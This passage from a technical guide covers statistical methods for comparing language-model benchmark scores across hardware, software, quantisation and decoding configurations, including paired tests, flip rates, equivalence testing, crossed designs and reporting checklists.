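The paired standard error is √(0.0903/25,282), or 0.19 points, which gives a 95% interval for the drop of about 0.4 to 1.2 points. If the evaluator wrongly treated the two runs as independent samples, the standard error would be √(2 × 0.4243 × 0.5757/25,282), or 0.44 points, and the interval would run from −0.1 to 1.7 points, which includes zero. Independent samples would need about 5.4 times as many questions to give an equally narrow interval.

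The loss on MATH could still have another cause, because the variant again ran on one GPU and the reference on eight. MATH accounts for about half of the net loss. Without it, the counts are *b* = 793 and *c* = 695, and the p-value is about 0.006, so the drop doesn't depend on MATH.

### Why gains and losses nearly cancel

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, introduced flips as a measure of how much compression changes a language model. They tested six quantisation methods on five chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families. Accuracy usually stayed within 2 points of the 16-bit original, while up to 13.6% of marks flipped on MMLU. For example, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 lost only 0.14 points on MMLU with 4-bit GPTQ weights, but 6.49% of its marks flipped, about 3.3% from right to wrong and about 3.2% from wrong to right.

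That near-balance is surprising, because random changes should turn more right answers wrong than wrong answers right. On a four-option question, any change to a right answer makes it wrong, but only one of the three possible changes to a wrong answer makes it right.

Dutta and colleagues explain the balance by the model's confidence in each answer, measured as the difference in probability between its top two options. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on MMLU, this difference averaged 0.758 when the model was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. Quantisation therefore changes wrong answers more often. The 4-bit bitsandbytes method changed 5.0% of right answers and 13.2% of wrong ones.

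The original model's accuracy was 63.17%, so the near-cancellation can be worked out:

- *Losses*: 5.0% of 63.17% is about 3.2% of all questions.
- *Changed wrong answers*: 13.2% of 36.83% is about 4.9% of all questions.
- *Gains*: the published drop and flip rate imply that about 2.4% of all questions changed from wrong to right, which is half of the 4.9%.

If the changes were random, only a third of the changed wrong answers would become right. The actual share is higher because the right option is more likely than the others to be a close second. These gains still don't fully offset the right answers that became wrong, so this model lost 0.78 points.

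### Identical scores with different answers

Later studies found the same pattern in other settings. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collected published marks for 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals, each on one task. The median flip rate was 12.0%, while the median change in accuracy was 2.2 points. Accuracy was identical in 145 comparisons, but individual marks had changed in 128 of them. In the most extreme case, a 4-bit model missed 34 of 198 questions that the original had answered correctly, and correctly answered 34 that the original had missed.

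These figures don't represent quantisation in general, because most come from amateur conversions of models from 2023. Many of the tests are also small, which makes exact ties more likely. In the newer part of the collection, which comes from a single company, the median flip rate was 4.8% and the median accuracy change was 0.9 points, still a ratio of about five.

In Fang and colleagues' comparison of two GPU types, one diffusion model's average score on the 500 programming problems of MBPP differed by only 0.2 points, but its pass-or-fail result changed on 4.6% of the problems. These figures correspond to 23 flips, 12 in one direction and 11 in the other.

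Fang and colleagues also report many flips when they changed the batch size used for scoring multiple-choice questions, but rounding probably caused few of them. The models estimate each option's likelihood by random sampling. For one model on PIQA, changing the batch size altered 12.3% of marks in an average pair of runs, and changing only the random seed altered 12.1%. Repeating the run with the same seed altered none.

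Differences on individual questions can cancel even more completely between two quantised versions of the same model. Singh made 4-bit versions of Qwen2.5-7B with GPTQ and AWQ, using the same calibration text for both methods, and repeated this with five different samples of text. On 1,000 GSM8K questions, GPTQ scored an average of 0.58 points higher, although 17.7% of marks differed. In five of eight combinations of model and benchmark, changing only the calibration sample reversed the order of the two methods. McNemar's test on one pair of quantised models would miss this variation, because it accounts for the choice of questions but not of calibration text. A significant result would therefore show that one of those two models is better, but not that the method used to make it is better.

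### When flips matter

Dutta and colleagues argue that a compressed model should behave like the original, so evaluators should measure the distance between the two as well as their accuracy. *Calibrate the Decisions That Change the Future* (Fan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) follows this advice and reports flip rates when comparing quantisation methods for models that read images and text.

Kübler and colleagues object that flips also occur when nothing is wrong. Their control runs had flip rates of 1.3% to 2.8%. The flip rate also did not separate good variants from bad ones. Among the 8B variants, FP8 had 8.71% flips and no loss of accuracy, while the FP8 KV cache had 9.03% and a clear loss. A rule that rejects any variant with at least 5% flips would have rejected both and accepted the 70B model in INT8, which had 4.18% flips but lost 0.61 points.

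The 5% rule treats as a limit a figure that Dutta and colleagues used only to describe their results. A test can start by assuming a 50:50 split of flips, because that follows from equal accuracy, but no particular flip rate follows from a model being undamaged. A control run provides a partial baseline for the flip rate. The FP8 model's rate of 8.71% is at least three times that of any control, so quantisation changed more answers than a change of engine or GPU did.

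Someone choosing a model for its average performance can ignore balanced flips, but they matter to a company that has already checked a model's answers to its customers' common questions. In this test, replacing the BF16 model with the FP8 one turned about 10% of the right answers (1,095) into wrong ones. It also produced 1,106 new right answers, but those don't help a customer who relied on one of the lost ones.

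Dutta and colleagues also claim that flips predict worse writing, but their evidence is weaker. GPT-4 graded replies to the 80 two-part prompts of MT-Bench on a ten-point scale. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 7.43 in 16 bits and between 6.80 and 7.23 after quantisation. But the version with 8-bit GPTQ weights lost 0.2 points even though only 0.26% of its MMLU marks had flipped, and one quantised 13-billion-parameter model gained 0.35. Dutta and colleagues attribute such gains to noise in the grading, which could also explain some of the losses. They describe flips as "only a warning" that behaviour has changed.

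### Combining several benchmarks

Evaluators usually run several benchmarks and want one verdict. Kübler and colleagues offer three ways to get it:

- *Pooled test*: add up *b* and *c* over all benchmarks and run McNemar's test once. Every question counts equally, so MMLU-Pro, with 12,032 questions, supplies almost half of the total in their suite.
- *Largest drop*: measure each benchmark's surplus of losses in standard deviations and take the largest. A simulation with fair coins shows how often the largest of six would be that high by chance.
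- *Fisher's method*: calculate a p-value for each of *T* benchmarks, add up their logarithms and multiply by −2. With no true drop anywhere, the result approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with 2*T* degrees of freedom.

Fisher's method can find a loss that no single benchmark shows clearly. If two benchmarks have p-values of 0.08 and 0.06, Fisher's test statistic is 10.7 and the combined p-value is 0.03. In the researchers' simulations, the pooled test was best at detecting a loss when every benchmark had a small one, and the largest-drop test was best when only one benchmark had a loss. Fisher's method ranked between them in both cases.

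The three tests can give different results. The 8B model with 8-bit weights passed the pooled test (p = 0.21) but failed the other two (p = 0.014 and 0.013), mainly because of GPQA, where it lost 17 questions and gained 4. It gained a net 25 questions on MMLU-Pro, which hid the GPQA loss in the pooled total.

This may well be a false alarm. The researchers examined more than a dozen variants and counted one as degraded if any of the three tests gave a p-value below 0.05, a rule that could flag up to 15% of undamaged variants. The INT8 version, which quantises the activations as well as the weights, got 27 GPQA questions wrong that the original model got right, and 24 right that the original got wrong. Trying new, similar questions would be a better check than running another statistical test on the same results.

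Questions that never flip add nothing to McNemar's test, so an evaluator checking many variants can save time by leaving them out. The researchers ran the original 8B model ten times on MMLU-Pro with a little random sampling and removed the 5,604 questions whose mark never changed. The remaining questions contained 86% of the flips caused by 4-bit weights and 89% of those caused by the FP8 KV cache. Accuracy on the reduced set is not comparable with published MMLU-Pro scores.

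### Scores that are not simply right or wrong

Some benchmarks give partial credit, for example for the overlap between a summary and a reference text. McNemar's test would need a cut-off to turn these scores into right and wrong, which treats a fall from 0.9 to 0.1 like a fall from 0.51 to 0.49. Kübler and colleagues use a permutation test instead:

1. For each question, subtract the variant's score from the reference score.
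2. Average the differences.
3. Give each difference a random sign and average again. If the two models are equally good, this should make no systematic difference.
4. Repeat step 3 *m* times and count the *k* averages at least as large as the real one. The p-value is (*k* + 1)/(*m* + 1).

With 8-bit weights, the 8B model's score on TruthfulQA, measured by word overlap, fell from 59.22% to 58.21%. The permutation test gave a p-value of 0.0014 for this drop, while McNemar's test gave 0.047 after a cut-off at 0.5 converted each answer's score to right or wrong. When answers are marked right or wrong to begin with, the two tests give almost the same p-values.

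The permutation test also suits benchmarks that sample several answers to each question. The evaluator first averages the marks for each question, because repeated answers are not new questions. Suppose a run loses 6 questions and gains 4, for a p-value of 0.38. Ten identical repeats would add no information, but counting them as separate questions would give 60 losses and 40 gains and lower the p-value to 0.03.

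### No significant drop is not equivalence

A p-value above 5% means that the test did not detect a loss, and a test with few questions will miss most losses. Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, calculate how large a change must be for a two-sided test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. At a flip rate of 10%, the change must be about 9 points with 100 questions and 4 points with 500. They compared 4-bit and FP16 models in 16 combinations of model and benchmark, with 500 questions each, and the largest change was 3.2 points. They had not kept the marks for individual questions, so they could not count the flips or run a paired test.

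To show that a variant is as good as its reference, an evaluator must first state a tolerance, the largest difference that would not matter. An *equivalence test* checks whether the data rule out a larger difference. The usual method is to run two one-sided tests, one against a loss as large as the tolerance and one against a gain that large. With each test at the 5% level, the variant passes if the 90% confidence interval for the drop in score lies within the tolerance in both directions. A *non-inferiority test* checks only for losses, so only the upper end of the interval must be below the tolerance.

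The table applies a tolerance of 2 points to two invented tests, each with 8% flips, and to two of the 8B variants.

| Comparison | Questions | *b* and *c* | Drop (points) | 90% interval | Significant drop? | Equivalent within 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small test | 200 | 9 and 7 | 1.0 | −2.3 to 4.3 | no | not shown |
| Larger test | 2,000 | 84 and 76 | 0.4 | −0.6 to 1.4 | no | yes |
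| FP8 | 25,282 | 1,095 and 1,106 | 0.0 | −0.3 to 0.3 | no | yes |
| FP8 KV cache | 25,282 | 1,241 and 1,042 | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 | yes | yes |

The small test found no significant drop, but the true loss could be 4 points. The KV-cache loss is significant, but small enough to count as equivalent within the 2-point tolerance. With a 1-point tolerance, FP8 would still count as equivalent, but the KV cache would not.

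Singh uses the flip rate to plan such tests. The proposed number of questions is

*N* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × flip rate / tolerance²

With 12% flips and a tolerance of 2 points, this gives 1,855 questions. Halving the tolerance quadruples that number. A harder benchmark can need fewer questions. The median flip rate in Singh's collection was 14.0% on MMLU and 4.8% on GPQA, which is harder, so MMLU needs about three times as many questions.

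The formula is meant to give an 80% chance of passing if there is no true difference. It does so for a non-inferiority test, but an equivalence test can fail on either side, which lowers the chance to about 60%. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 restores the 80% chance, and the example then needs about 2,570 questions. A small true loss would increase the number of questions needed further.

Recent studies have begun to state a tolerance, the largest drop in score that still counts as non-inferior. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) sets it at 3 points, or about 16 of 542 programming tasks, and combines the exact McNemar test with a non-inferiority test. After a correction for multiple tests, a 4-bit format was non-inferior for a 3-billion-parameter model (p < 0.001). For models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, the p-value was 0.051, so the study could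 not rule out a 3-point loss at the 5% level.

*Steering Under Compression* (2026) measures how much accuracy models lose when researchers steer their behaviour. It labels each comparison with FP16 as equivalent, meaningfully worse or inconclusive. With a 3-point tolerance, all results for individual models were inconclusive, but the combined INT8 result was within the tolerance.

Developers of compression methods still rarely make such statements. Singh examined 16 claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, taken from research papers, model descriptions and company documents. None stated a tolerance in advance, and none came with the marks for individual questions on the relevant benchmarks. Of the 11 claims with enough detail to check, 10 had enough questions for a 2-point tolerance by Singh's formula, which somewhat underestimates the number needed to show equivalence.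 Publishing the marks, typically a file of a few megabytes, would have let readers run the paired tests themselves.

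## Designing and reporting a comparison across configurations

Before comparing scores from different configurations, an evaluator has to decide what to estimate. Three common targets need different runs:

| Target | Typical question | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Score in one named configuration | Which model will do better on our server? | Both models in exactly that configuration |
| Average over plausible configurations | Which model is better for people with many different setups? | Both models in several configurations from a stated list |
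| Effect of a configuration | Does the new GPU lower the score? | One model on the same questions, with only the GPU changed |

A company choosing a model for its own server can ignore other GPUs. A leaderboard whose readers use many kinds of hardware should report the average score across configurations. A single run samples only one of those configurations, even in a deterministic mode. Measuring the effect of a configuration requires a paired comparison on the same questions, such as McNemar's test.

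The evaluator also has to decide whether the benchmark's questions matter in themselves or as a sample of similar questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of two models that answer 50 and 52 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly. The second model did better on those questions, and always will if neither model's answers change. But across new sets of 100 questions, each score would vary with a standard deviation of about 5, so the first model could easily score higher on another set.

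### Separating the model from the machine

A simple description of the scores has five parts:

score = overall mean + model effect + configuration effect + interaction + residual

The model effect is how far a model's average score lies above or below the overall mean, and the configuration effect is the same difference for a configuration's average. The interaction is any gain or loss beyond these two effects that a model has in a particular configuration. The residual is the variation between repeats of the same run.

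Suppose two models have these accuracies on two machines, after enough repeats to make the residual negligible:

| | Machine 1 | Machine 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 72% | 66% | 69% |
| Model B | 68% | 64% | 66% |
| Average | 70% | 65% | 67.5% |

Model A's effect is +1.5 points and machine 1's is +2.5. Adding both to the overall mean gives a predicted score of 71.5% for A on machine 1. The actual score is 72%, so the interaction is 0.5 points.

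If the evaluator had run only A on machine 2 and B on machine 1, B would have appeared to lead by 68% to 66%, even though A is better on both machines. The evaluator would have seen the same scores if the machines were equivalent and B were 2 points better. Adding questions or repeats would make the scores more precise, but it would not separate the effect of the model from that of the machine.

A *crossed design* runs every model in every configuration. Here it takes four runs instead of two, and it shows both A's lead on each machine (4 and 2 points) and the machine's effect on each model (6 and 4 points).

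Each combination also needs repeated runs. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which studies benchmarks graded by language models, uses three runs per combination because a single run can't separate the interaction from the residual. Repeating a greedy run on a deterministic engine doesn't help, because every repeat would give the same score and any luck on near-ties would still count as an interaction. The repeats have to differ in something that shouldn't matter, such as the random seed of a sampled run.

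### When the ranking reverses

A large enough interaction changes which model wins:

| | Machine 1 | Machine 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 72% | 65% | 68.5% |
| Model B | 68% | 67% | 67.5% |

If model A leads model B by 4 points on machine 1 and trails by 2 on machine 2, its average lead of 1 point is useful to someone who will use both machines equally, but misleading to someone who will use only one.

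Before reporting a reversal, the evaluator should test the difference between the two leads, which is 6 points here. For each question, the evaluator subtracts B's mark from A's on each machine, then subtracts one machine's result from the other's. The average of these values over all questions is the difference between the leads, and their spread gives its standard error. If the noise in the two leads is independent, their difference has twice the variance of either one, so measuring it as precisely as a single lead takes twice as many questions.

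The reversal between Qwen3 4B and the DeepSeek model in Pape and colleagues' GPQA results, described earlier, came from a 3-point change in the lead, or six of 198 questions. Most gaps between models were much larger, so the five models kept the same order as in transformers in 19 of 20 combinations of engine and benchmark.

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran two models on AIME 2024, each in the same two evaluation programs, and averaged three seeds. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B scored 26.6% in both programs, while S1.1-7B scored 22.2% in one and 17.7% in the other. DeepSeek's lead was therefore 4.4 points in one program and 8.9 in the other, a difference of only four answers out of 90. That difference may be noise, since its standard error is almost 5 points, based on the variation between seeds that the paper reports elsewhere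 for these models.

Changing the benchmark can matter more. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested models on four safety benchmarks, each with four scaffolds, the programs that wrap a model and manage its calls. The interaction between model and benchmark accounted for about 59% of the random variance. That share is uncertain because the analysis included only five models, but it suggests that a model's rank on one of these benchmarks is a poor guide to its rank on another.

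### Which noise more runs reduce

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of a score into two parts. Questions differ in difficulty, and a model that samples may answer the same question differently each time. With *n* independent questions and *K* answers to each,

Var(average score) = [Var(*x*) + E(*σ*²)/*K*] / *n*

Here *x* is the model's chance of getting a question right, and E(*σ*²) is the average variance of a single answer. More answers per question reduce only the second term, while more questions reduce both.

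Suppose the model's chances of answering each question correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then Var(*x*) is 1/12 and E(*σ*²) is 1/6. Answering each question twice reduces the total variance by a third, and answering it four times reduces it by half, but no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

The questions also have to be independent. The mathematics benchmark MGSM contains 250 problems, each in ten languages. In Miller's data, treating all 2,500 versions as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points, while grouping the translations of each problem gave 1.62.

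For two models on the same questions, the smallest difference that a test has an 80% chance of detecting at the 5% level is

*δ* = 2.80 × √[(*ω*² + *σ*²ᴬ/*K* + *σ*²ᴮ/*K*) / *n*]

where *ω*² is the variance between questions in the gap between the two models' chances, and *σ*²ᴬ and *σ*²ᴮ are their average answer variances. With 198 questions, evenly spread chances and a correlation of 0.5 between the models, *δ* falls from 12.9 points with one answer per question to 6.8 with ten. (Miller gives 13.2 and 7.5, but those figures use an *ω*² of 1/9, which corresponds to a correlation of one-third. A correlation of 0.5 gives 1/12.)

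Wang measured sampling noise and question noise for more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that sampling noise is usually larger in paired comparisons, so averaging several answers to each question is often worthwhile. On HumanEval, a typical pair of models must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant if the comparison is unpaired and uses one answer per question. Pairing or averaging alone lowers this threshold to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

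The balance depends on the task. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, fitted a statistical model that separates the two kinds of variation. According to NIST's *New Report* on this work, a set of language models averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments are valid. Their answers to the same question varied more when they judged arguments, so repeated answers would help more on that task.

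Neither term in Miller's formula covers differences between configurations, and Pape and colleagues point out that repeating runs can't remove systematic differences between engines. Suppose the lead of one model over another varies between configurations with a standard deviation of *τ*. If the evaluator uses *C* configurations and asks the same questions in each,

Var(lead) = *ω*²/*n* + *τ*²/*C* + (*σ*²ᴬ + *σ*²ᴮ)/(*n* × *K* × *C*)

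The table uses the same values as before, with *τ* at 1 point:

| Questions | Answers per question in each configuration | Configurations | Total answers per model | Standard error of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 1 | 500 | 3.1 points |
| 500 | 4 | 1 | 2,000 | 2.1 points |
| 500 | 1 | 4 | 2,000 | 1.9 points |
| 2,000 | 1 | 1 | 2,000 | 1.8 points |

Running the questions once in each of four configurations gives a more precise result than running them four times in one configuration. Both produce the same number of answers, but each new configuration also supplies a new sample. Adding questions helps most here, but with a single configuration the standard error cannot fall below 1 point, however many questions or samples are used. If the goal is to estimate the score in one named configuration, the *τ* term disappears.

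Rounding differences mostly act like sampling noise and largely cancel on a big benchmark. An unwanted repetition penalty lowers the scores on many items together, so its effect should be counted in *τ* and does not shrink as the benchmark grows.

### One greedy run or many sampled ones

A single greedy run works well for testing the configuration itself, because without sampling the evaluator can trace every changed answer to the first token that changed. It also works for evaluating a model for a product that will use greedy decoding, provided the benchmark is large or the answers are short. On a small benchmark with long answers, averaging many sampled runs is safer, as tests by Yuan and colleagues showed.

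Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. On a true-or-false test where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, the score for one sampled answer has a variance of 1/4, of which 1/12 comes from differences between questions and 1/6 from sampling. With greedy decoding, the model always answers correctly when that chance is above one-half and always answers incorrectly when it is below. The variance is still 1/4, but it now comes entirely from differences between questions, so repeated answers can't reduce it. If the chances instead run evenly from one-third to 1, greedy decoding also raises the average score from 67% to 75%.

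Greedy decoding can also make some reasoning models repeat themselves. Pape and colleagues mention this problem with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, so its greedy scores may understate what it can do.

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten sampled runs for contests of 30 or 40 problems. They ran nine reasoning models 20 times each and report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across seeds. The 15 is probably a range rather than a standard deviation, because a score on 30 independent answers can't have a standard deviation above 9.1 points, and no standard deviation for AIME in the paper's main results exceeds 8.9.

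Ten runs can reliably detect only large differences. With a standard deviation of 6 points between runs, ten runs of each model give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 7.5 points on the same problems. Detecting a 3-point gap would take about 63 runs of each, close to the 64 that DeepSeek used for its own scores.

Published gains can disappear when a benchmark is run repeatedly. The OpenRS developers reported improvements of 10 to 15% on mathematics benchmarks over the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model they started from. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran AIME 2024 with ten seeds, the three OpenRS models scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%, not significantly different from the original model's 28.7%.

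They also ran the same models on five computing clusters with different GPUs. Even after averaging over seeds, AIME accuracy differed by up to 8 points for an OpenRS model and 6 for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Sampling could explain much of this. If each average covered ten seeds, as was usual in the study, the highest and lowest of the five DeepSeek averages would typically differ by 4.6 points by chance. For the OpenRS models, the expected difference is 3.4 to 5.7 points, so the 8-point difference is somewhat better evidence of a hardware effect.

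Individual marks give a much better estimate of sampling noise than the spread of a few total scores. In Wang's simulation of 100 questions and five runs, that estimate had about 500 times less variance. The method assumes that the noise affects each question separately, so it would miss a configuration change that lowers many marks together.

### Choosing the best configuration afterwards

If an evaluator tries several configurations and reports the best score, that score will usually be too high. Suppose the configurations are equally good and their scores have a standard deviation of 2 points from noise alone. The best of two will on average be 1.1 points above the true value, the best of four 2.1 points and the best of ten 3.1. A model tested in ten configurations would therefore appear about 3 points better than an equally good model tested in one.

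The bias can be larger on a small benchmark. In Yuan and colleagues' BF16 contest results, the reasoning model's best score on A100 GPUs was almost 8 points above its average.

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend choosing the best temperature for each model and keeping it fixed across tasks. This can be fairer than forcing one temperature on every model, but only if each model gets the same number of attempts and the evaluator chooses the temperature using questions that don't count toward the final score. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, suggests using 70 to 80% of the questions for tuning and the rest for the final score. It also recommends recording the settings that evaluators tried and discarded.

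On a 30-problem contest, that split would leave only six to nine problems for the final score, so tuning on an earlier year's contest is more practical. Rerunning the chosen configuration on the same questions with new seeds removes any advantage it gained from lucky samples, but the configuration may still suit those questions unusually well.

### When a model fits only one machine

A crossed design is impossible if one model can't run on one of the machines. If A runs on both machines and B only on machine 2, the evaluator can still compare them fairly on machine 2. Predicting B's score on machine 1 would require assuming that changing machines affects both models' scores equally.

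If A runs only on machine 1 and B only on machine 2, a third model that runs on both can act as a bridge:

| | Machine 1 | Machine 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 74% | cannot run |
| Model B | cannot run | 72% |
| Bridge model | 61% | 58% |

A beats the bridge model by 13 points on machine 1, and B beats it by 14 on machine 2. The adjusted comparison therefore puts B ahead by 1 point, although the raw scores put A ahead by 2. The adjusted figure combines four noisy scores instead of two, which roughly doubles its variance, and it assumes that changing machines shifts every model's score by the same amount. Running several bridge models tests that assumption. If one loses 1 point on machine 2 and another loses 6, the adjustment is unreliable. If the machines differ only in rounding, the true effect on a large benchmark is probably close to zero, and the adjustment may add more noise than it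 removes.

A similar problem arises when a large model fits in memory only in 4 bits. On a 48-gigabyte GPU, an evaluator might compare a 70-billion-parameter model in 4 bits with a 14-billion-parameter model in BF16. This is a fair way to choose which model to run on that GPU, but the result applies only to those models in those formats. Running both in 4 bits removes the difference in format, though quantisation may still hurt one model more than the other.

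### What to report

Readers often can't tell which configuration produced a score. Pape and colleagues used a language model to classify more than 35,000 papers from five leading conferences between 2023 and 2025, and found 9,018 that ran open models locally. Of these, 2,257 provided no code, and only 820 of those (36%) named the inference engine. Published code doesn't always identify the configuration either, since 1,778 of the 5,638 GitHub repositories that contained code had no file listing the software they needed.

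Other settings are missing even more often. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined 50,461 public results, each for one model, benchmark and metric. The temperature was missing from 93.9% and the maximum reply length from 95.6%. Part of the data came from leaderboards, so some evaluators may have published these settings elsewhere. The study's minimum requirements for rerunning a test don't include the hardware or random seed, so a record that meets them could still omit much of the configuration.

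The following list is enough for most comparisons. The example is invented and uses the scores from the first two-machine table.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Target | Average lead of model A over model B on two named servers, for questions like these |
| Models | Exact revision of both sets of weights |
| Number formats | BF16 weights, activations and KV cache |
| Hardware | Server 1: one H100. Server 2: one A100. Both 80 GB |
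| Software | vLLM 0.28.0 in a saved container; FlashAttention 3 on the H100 and 2 on the A100 |
| Engine settings | At most 32 requests at once; prefix caching off; chunked prefill on; deterministic mode off |
| Prompt | Each model's own chat template with a fixed date; input token IDs saved |
| Decoding | Temperature 0.7; no penalties; limit of 32,768 tokens |
| Questions and scoring | 1,000 questions; benchmark version and answer-extraction rule stated |
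| Runs | Four seeds per model on each server, 16,000 replies in total |
| Settings tried | Three temperatures per model, on 200 separate questions |
| Failures | Six replies reached the length limit and counted as wrong; no failed requests |
| Scores | A: 72% and 66%. B: 68% and 64% |
| Result | A leads by 3.0 points on average (95% interval 0.8 to 5.2), by 4.0 on server 1 and 2.0 on server 2 |
| Files | Every reply and mark, with the engine logs |

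For a hosted model, Pape and colleagues recommend reporting the provider, the exact model identifier, the date and all request settings. If a routing service chose the host, the report should also name the host that answered each request and state whether the service could retry or switch hosts. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) offers a shared file format with fields for the hosting service or local engine, the generation settings and the individual replies. Other researchers can then run paired tests without repeating the evaluation.
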